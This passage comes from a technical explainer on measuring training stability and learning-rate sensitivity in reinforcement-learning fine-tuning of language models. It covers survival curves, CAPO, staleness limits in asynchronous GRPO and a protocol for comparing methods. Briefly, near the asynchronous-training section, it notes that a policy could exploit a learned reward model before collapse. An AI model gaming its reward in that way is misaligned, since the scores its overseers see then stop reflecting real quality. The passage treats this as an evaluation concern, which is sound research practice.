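| Survival at 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Share of runs that reach the horizon | 10% | 100% |
| Average loss from mistuning | Mean gap between the peak score and the score at each tested rate | 20.6 | 4.8 |

B is the safer choice for a single very expensive run, but someone who can search over learning rates and restart a failed run might still choose A.

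These measures depend on the researcher's choices. If "stable" meant nine runs out of ten, A's largest stable rate would double. If the sweep had stopped at 10⁻⁶, the average losses from mistuning would be 6 and 4, and the methods would look almost equally robust. The width needs a minimum score because a run with a tiny learning rate avoids collapse by hardly changing the model. For the same reason, a method that never improves on its starting model loses nothing from mistuning, so the average loss means little without the peak score.

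The whole curve of score against learning rate also shows how sensitive a method is. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a method insensitive if the curve is fairly flat over a wide range, and highly sensitive if performance changes a lot within a narrow range. If the best score is at either end of the tested range, the sweep may have missed the real peak.

### Sensitivity to the learning rate and to the task

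Learning-rate sensitivity is the average loss from mistuning, written for a training loss instead of a score:

sensitivity = average over η of [ min( ℓ(η), ℓ₀ ) − ℓ* ]

Here η is the learning rate, ℓ(η) is the final loss at that rate, ℓ₀ is the loss of the untrained network, and ℓ* is the best final loss in the range. Capping the loss at ℓ₀ keeps one diverged run with a very large loss from dominating the average. A score out of 100 is already bounded, so it doesn't need the cap. In RLHF, a collapsed policy can be far worse than the model it started from, and the cap would hide that damage.

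Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, studied how the final loss depends on the learning rate at different model sizes. They found that instabilities other teams had reported only in large models also appeared in small ones at high learning rates, and that the remedies used at large scale worked on the small models too. Testing a small model at a range of high learning rates may therefore help predict instabilities at larger scale with little compute. These experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, so whether this approach also works for policy collapse needs to be tested separately.

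Hyperparameter sensitivity covers several tasks and settings at once. It measures how much a method depends on separate tuning for each task:

sensitivity = average over tasks of the best score on each task − best average score from one shared setting

The researcher first rescales the scores so that the tasks are comparable. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied this kind of analysis to several ways of normalizing advantages. These normalizations improved performance but made it more sensitive to hyperparameters, and sometimes increased the number of hyperparameters that mattered. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is a different normalization, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a change can raise peak performance while narrowing the range of hyperparameters that are stable.

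### Runs that end before they collapse

The share of surviving runs ignores when the others failed. A survival curve shows the estimated share of runs that have not collapsed by each update. A run that ends without collapsing is *censored*: its collapse time is unknown, but it must be later than the last update. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate is

S(t) = product over collapse times up to t of (1 − d / n)

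where d is the number of runs that collapse at that time and n is the number still running just before it.

Suppose one of five runs collapses at update 200, one stops at 300 because of a hardware fault, one collapses at 500, and two reach update 1,000. After the first collapse, S is 4/5, or 0.80. Three runs are still going just before update 500, so the second collapse reduces S to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53. Counting the interrupted run as a survivor would give 0.60, and leaving it out would give 0.50. The method assumes that the reason a run is interrupted is unrelated to its risk of collapse. If someone stops runs because their entropy looks alarming and records them as censored, the curve will overstate stability.

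Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, compared three ways of setting the exploration noise for a 450-million-parameter robot policy trained with PPO on seven tasks, using three seeds for each method. They counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting value. Using the average success rate over the last five evaluations, 5 of 21 task results had collapsed with fixed noise, 15 with learned noise and none with their noise controller. When they counted a single evaluation below the threshold at any time as a collapse, the numbers were 13, 17 and 1.

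The ranking is the same either way, but the count for fixed noise more than doubles. The 21 results per method also come from only three runs. Tasks learned by the same policy can fail together, so these results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent runs would be.

### Raising the learning rate fivefold

*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* tested several methods under deliberately harsh settings by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on problems with automatically checked answers. The experiment raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size from 1,152 to 96. The trainer made one update per batch, so PPO's clipping rule had no effect on the main comparison. Each method ran with five seeds and no KL penalty.

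Under high learning rates, every method at first needed fewer responses to learn than under the standard settings. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE then collapsed to well below the base model's accuracy and stopped learning. The researchers' own method, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), stayed stable. It needed 30 times fewer responses than GRPO did at the standard settings on the MATH benchmark, and 9 times fewer on an average of eight benchmarks.

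CAPO uses GRPO's objective but leaves out tokens that it predicts will cause too large a change. For each token, it calculates a proposed update to the model's last layer only, using its own copy of Adam's running averages. It then estimates two effects of that update. The predicted policy shift is

m_F = ½ (u · v)²

where u is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits, and v is the change in the logits that the proposed update would cause. The second quantity, m_H, is the predicted change in the objective, including a term for its curvature. CAPO drops the token if m_F exceeds one threshold or the size of m_H exceeds another. It then updates the whole model on the remaining tokens.

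In the three-token example from the first section, the policy sampled "no", so u is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) and v is (−0.035, 0.049, −0.014). Their dot product u · v is 0.055, which makes m_F about 0.0015. This is about twice the actual KL divergence of 0.0007 because m_F is calculated from the sampled token alone. Averaging over all three tokens gives the right value. CAPO would drop this token because its m_F is above the threshold of 0.0001.

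The masking removed about 8% of tokens early in training and less than 2% later, and added about 3% to the time per update. Adding the masking to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse, but only when the prediction was based on Adam's update rule. Both methods still collapsed when it was based on plain gradient steps.

The predictions only need to be accurate enough to identify the dangerous tokens. Their rank correlation with measured changes in the policy was between 0.46 and 0.62.

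The paper also proves that CAPO can guarantee improvement, but the proof has little bearing on these runs, so the case for CAPO rests on the experiments. For responses of 1,024 tokens and a policy-shift threshold of 0.0001, the proof requires a predicted gain of more than 8,500 times the largest possible advantage. It also requires each accepted update to have a minimum predicted benefit, while the code accepts tokens whose predicted benefit is small or even slightly negative.

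To test whether the usual safeguards would have been enough, the researchers used each batch two or five times so that clipping could take effect. GRPO still collapsed with ε = 0.2. Narrower clipping ranges made it more stable but less accurate, and this trade-off was worse with five uses than with two. In a separate test of KL penalties, only the strongest, β = 1, reduced the catastrophic updates, but it also lowered accuracy.

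The evidence that CAPO tolerates these settings is good, since it comes from five seeds, more than most such studies use. But the experiment changed the learning rate and batch size together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also tested only one aggressive setting, so the largest stable learning rate of each method is still unknown. Runs lasted 100 updates, and the learning rate declined after a short warm-up, so a longer run at a constant rate would be a harder test.

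Another concern is that CAPO's two thresholds were set by hand, with values that differ across its three versions by factors of up to 100 and 200. The three baselines in the main comparison had no comparable safeguard to tune. The tests of clipping and KL penalties partly make up for this, but only for GRPO.

### A stability boundary in asynchronous training

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, mapped a boundary by varying the learning rate η and the staleness of the data together. In their system, the processors that generate rollouts receive the latest policy once every S updates, so the data are fresh right after each synchronization and up to S − 1 updates old just before the next.

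The experiments used standard GRPO to train Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The clipping parameter ε was 0.2 and the KL coefficient was 0.001. The table shows the update at which collapse was recorded. Both models gave identical results.

| Synchronization interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
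| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on Sη, the product of the interval and the learning rate. Every run with Sη of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the largest stable learning rate. Further runs with the larger model at S = 32 stayed stable up to η = 8 × 10⁻⁸, which places the collapse threshold between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

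Once a run was past the boundary, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate but not on S:

collapse time ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η

These two rules predict results for settings outside the table. With S = 16 and η = 4 × 10⁻⁷, Sη is 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the run should collapse. The predicted time is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / (4 × 10⁻⁷) = 80 updates, or five synchronizations.

The researchers explain both rules with a simplified model. Stale data bias each update, and the possible bias grows with the distance the policy has moved since the last synchronization, which is roughly proportional to Sη. If the bias reinforces the movement that caused it, the policy keeps drifting in one direction. Adam keeps the step size nearly constant, so the policy covers about the same distance per unit of learning rate. It then leaves the region where the surrogate objective is reliable once the learning rates of its updates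 add up to a fixed total. The researchers did not measure whether the bias reinforces the drift or how far the parameters moved.

### How precise the collapse times are

The collapse times match the formula exactly in all nine collapsing settings for each Llama model, but this match is less precise than it looks because the researchers could detect a collapse only in the first rollouts after a synchronization. At S = 32, a recorded time of 32 could mean that the policy collapsed at any point in the first 32 updates.

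The choice of learning rates also helped the formula match the recorded times. The predicted times are 32, 64, 160 and 320, all multiples of 32 and therefore of all three intervals, so rounding up to the next synchronization never produced a mismatch. At η = 4 × 10⁻⁷, the formula predicts collapse at update 80 for every interval, but the nearest updates at which a run with S = 32 could record it are 64 and 96. Under the simplified model, the recorded times are consistent with any value of the formula's constant between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

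Most settings were run with one seed. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, where three seeds gave the same collapse times at all four learning rates. This agreement is reassuring, but collapse times are measured most coarsely at S = 32, so differences of up to about 30 updates would not have shown.

An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at S = 16 collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 for the three higher learning rates, after twice as many updates as the Llama models. It was stable at η = 10⁻⁷, so its boundary falls in the same range of Sη. The training problems also differed, so the later collapses may not be due to the model. Anyone using the formula would have to re-estimate the constant for their own setup.

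Stale data can't explain every collapse, because the GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE runs in the CAPO experiments and the GRPO runs that failed on Countdown were all fully on-policy. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other failures are still possible at S = 1.

All of these experiments based rewards on checked answers. With a learned reward, stale data should bias updates in much the same way, but the boundary and the constant could differ. The policy could also start to exploit the reward model long before the predicted collapse.

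### When a lower learning rate only delays collapse

At S = 32, lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 160 to update 320. Both runs were past the boundary, and they collapsed at the same cumulative learning rate, summed over updates. Stopping both at update 200 would have wrongly suggested that the lower rate prevented the collapse.

At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the formula would predict a collapse at update 400, but the run was still stable after about 1,400 updates. This is much better evidence of a real boundary than survival to update 400 would have been, but it doesn't prove that the run would never collapse.

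A comparison across learning rates should match the sum of the learning rates over all updates, not the number of updates. If a run at 10⁻⁶ lasts 1,000 updates, a run at 5 × 10⁻⁷ needs 2,000 to have the same opportunity to fail.

### Gradient cosine as a warning

Song and colleagues also tracked the cosine between successive gradients:

c = (gₜ · gₜ₋₁) / ( ‖gₜ‖ ‖gₜ₋₁‖ )

The cosine similarity between successive gradients is near 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are mostly unrelated noise. In stable runs, it rose while the policy was learning quickly and then settled near zero. The runs at the two highest learning rates were short, and it stayed high for much of their duration.

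Near the boundary, the cosine gave little warning of collapse. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the collapse, so a low cosine doesn't show that a run is safe. It may have stayed low because parameters with large, noisy gradients dominate the cosine, while Adam rescales each parameter separately. A group of parameters with tiny but consistent gradients could then move steadily in one direction without affecting the cosine much. A high cosine early in training can also be harmless.

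### A sudden spike in the learning rate

A perturbation test disturbs a run that is going well and measures whether it recovers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran one on the simulated robot task HalfCheetah in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*. They multiplied the learning rate by ten for ten steps, 30% of the way through training. PPO collapsed and did not recover. Soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), whose returns before the spike were similar to PPO's, kept learning.

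SAC and TD3 keep a large store of past experience, so after a bad update they still train mostly on data from the earlier, better policy, while PPO's next batch comes from the damaged policy. This could explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it, and the paper does not report the number of seeds for this comparison. RLHF on language models rarely uses SAC or TD3, so the result is more useful as an example of the comparison method than as a ranking of the algorithms.

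The same test would be easy to run in RLHF. The trainer copies a healthy checkpoint along with Adam's running averages, applies the spike, returns to the normal rate, and measures

recovery = (final score − lowest score) / (score before the spike − lowest score)

If the score drops from 65 to 35 and then climbs back to 59, the run has recovered 24 of the 30 lost points, or 80%. The spike must come at the same point in training for every method, because in the researchers' experiments runs often recovered from early disturbances, while late ones frequently caused permanent collapse. A spike is also a different test from a constantly high learning rate, which can cause a slow drift that ten steps would not reveal.

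### Sweeps on preference data

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence with a learned reward. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers and a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They searched over settings for PPO, GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without rollouts or a separate reward model. For each run, they report the largest gain in the learned reward within a fixed range of KL divergence from the starting model.

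| Task | Method | Runs | Learning rates | Lowest and highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | GRPO | 13 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.89 to 2.12 |
| Safety | PPO | 13 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.92 to 2.08 |
| Safety | DPO | 18 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.51 to 1.69 |
| Summaries | GRPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Summaries | PPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Summaries | DPO | 18 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 to 0.22 |

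On the safety task, the best PPO and GRPO runs are almost equal, but PPO's results vary far more. Every GRPO run on that task used a lower learning rate than every PPO run, and the batch sizes also differed, so these results don't show that GRPO is more stable. PPO might vary just as little at GRPO's learning rates.

DPO is the only method tested on the same full hyperparameter grid for both tasks, so its hyperparameter sensitivity can be calculated. The estimated maximum gain for any policy within the KL range is 2.764 for safety and 0.387 for summaries. When tuned separately for each task, DPO reached 61% and 56% of these limits, an average of 58.7%. The best single setting for both tasks averaged 53.7%, so the sensitivity is 5 percentage points. The better learning rate depended on the task. With a weak KL constraint (β = 0.01) and a batch size of 128, raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶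 cut the gain on safety from 1.69 to 0.52 but nearly doubled it on summaries, from 0.11 to 0.20.

These sweeps measure each run's peak gain, so a run that gained 2.0 and then collapsed would still count as 2.0. On summarization, the researchers left PPO's two highest-scoring runs out of their main comparison because the curves were too noisy. The gains are also measured with the same learned reward the runs were trained on, so they can't reveal overoptimization.

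The ranking of PPO and GRPO depends on how one summarizes the reward curve. GRPO had the higher peak reward on both tasks, but in a separate check with five seeds, PPO had the larger area under the curve of reward against KL divergence, averaging 5.0 to GRPO's 4.1 on safety and 2.2 to 1.7 on summaries.

### A protocol for RLHF

A fair comparison should use the same starting model, reward model, prompts, response lengths and batch size for every method. It should test every method at the same learning rates, for example doubling the rate at each step, from one at which the model barely learns to one at which every method collapses. Since heavy reuse of rollouts damaged every GRPO model in the 80-model sweep, the comparison should also vary the number of updates per batch. The researcher should fix the collapse criterion in advance and score held-out responses independently of the reward model.

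The same learning rate can move the policy by different amounts under different methods, so a comparison of stability should also account for the size of each policy update. Suppose that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, method A moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.0004 per update and method B by 0.0001. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the learning rate, so B needs a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to match A. If B remains stable at twice A's learning rate but fails at the same KL per update, it tolerates the higher rate only because it takes smaller steps at a given rate. B is more stable than A if it also remains stable under larger policy changes.

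Both comparisons are useful because practitioners set the learning rate directly. The trainer should measure the KL divergence after each update, early in the run while the policies are still similar.

Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, including runs that tune method-specific settings such as CAPO's thresholds. The researcher should fix those settings before the learning-rate sweep. Retuning one method's thresholds at every learning rate would unfairly widen its stable range unless the other methods were retuned too.

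The number of seeds limits what the results can show. If none of n runs collapses, the upper limit on the true collapse rate at 95% confidence (one-sided) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no runs collapse, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the collapse rate is 45% for five seeds, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. Getting it below 5% takes 59 seeds. Differences between methods are easier to establish when they are extreme. With five runs per method, if the methods were equally stable, a split of five collapses to none in either direction would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and a split of three to none about 17% of the time.

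Extra seeds are most useful near the stability boundary, where the outcome is uncertain. Testing two methods at six learning rates with five seeds each takes 60 runs. With 56 runs, a researcher could instead use two seeds at every rate to find each method's boundary, then add eight more at each of the rates just below and just above it, for a total of ten seeds at those rates. A final check with new seeds is worthwhile because choosing those rates from the first results can make the boundary look sharper than it is.
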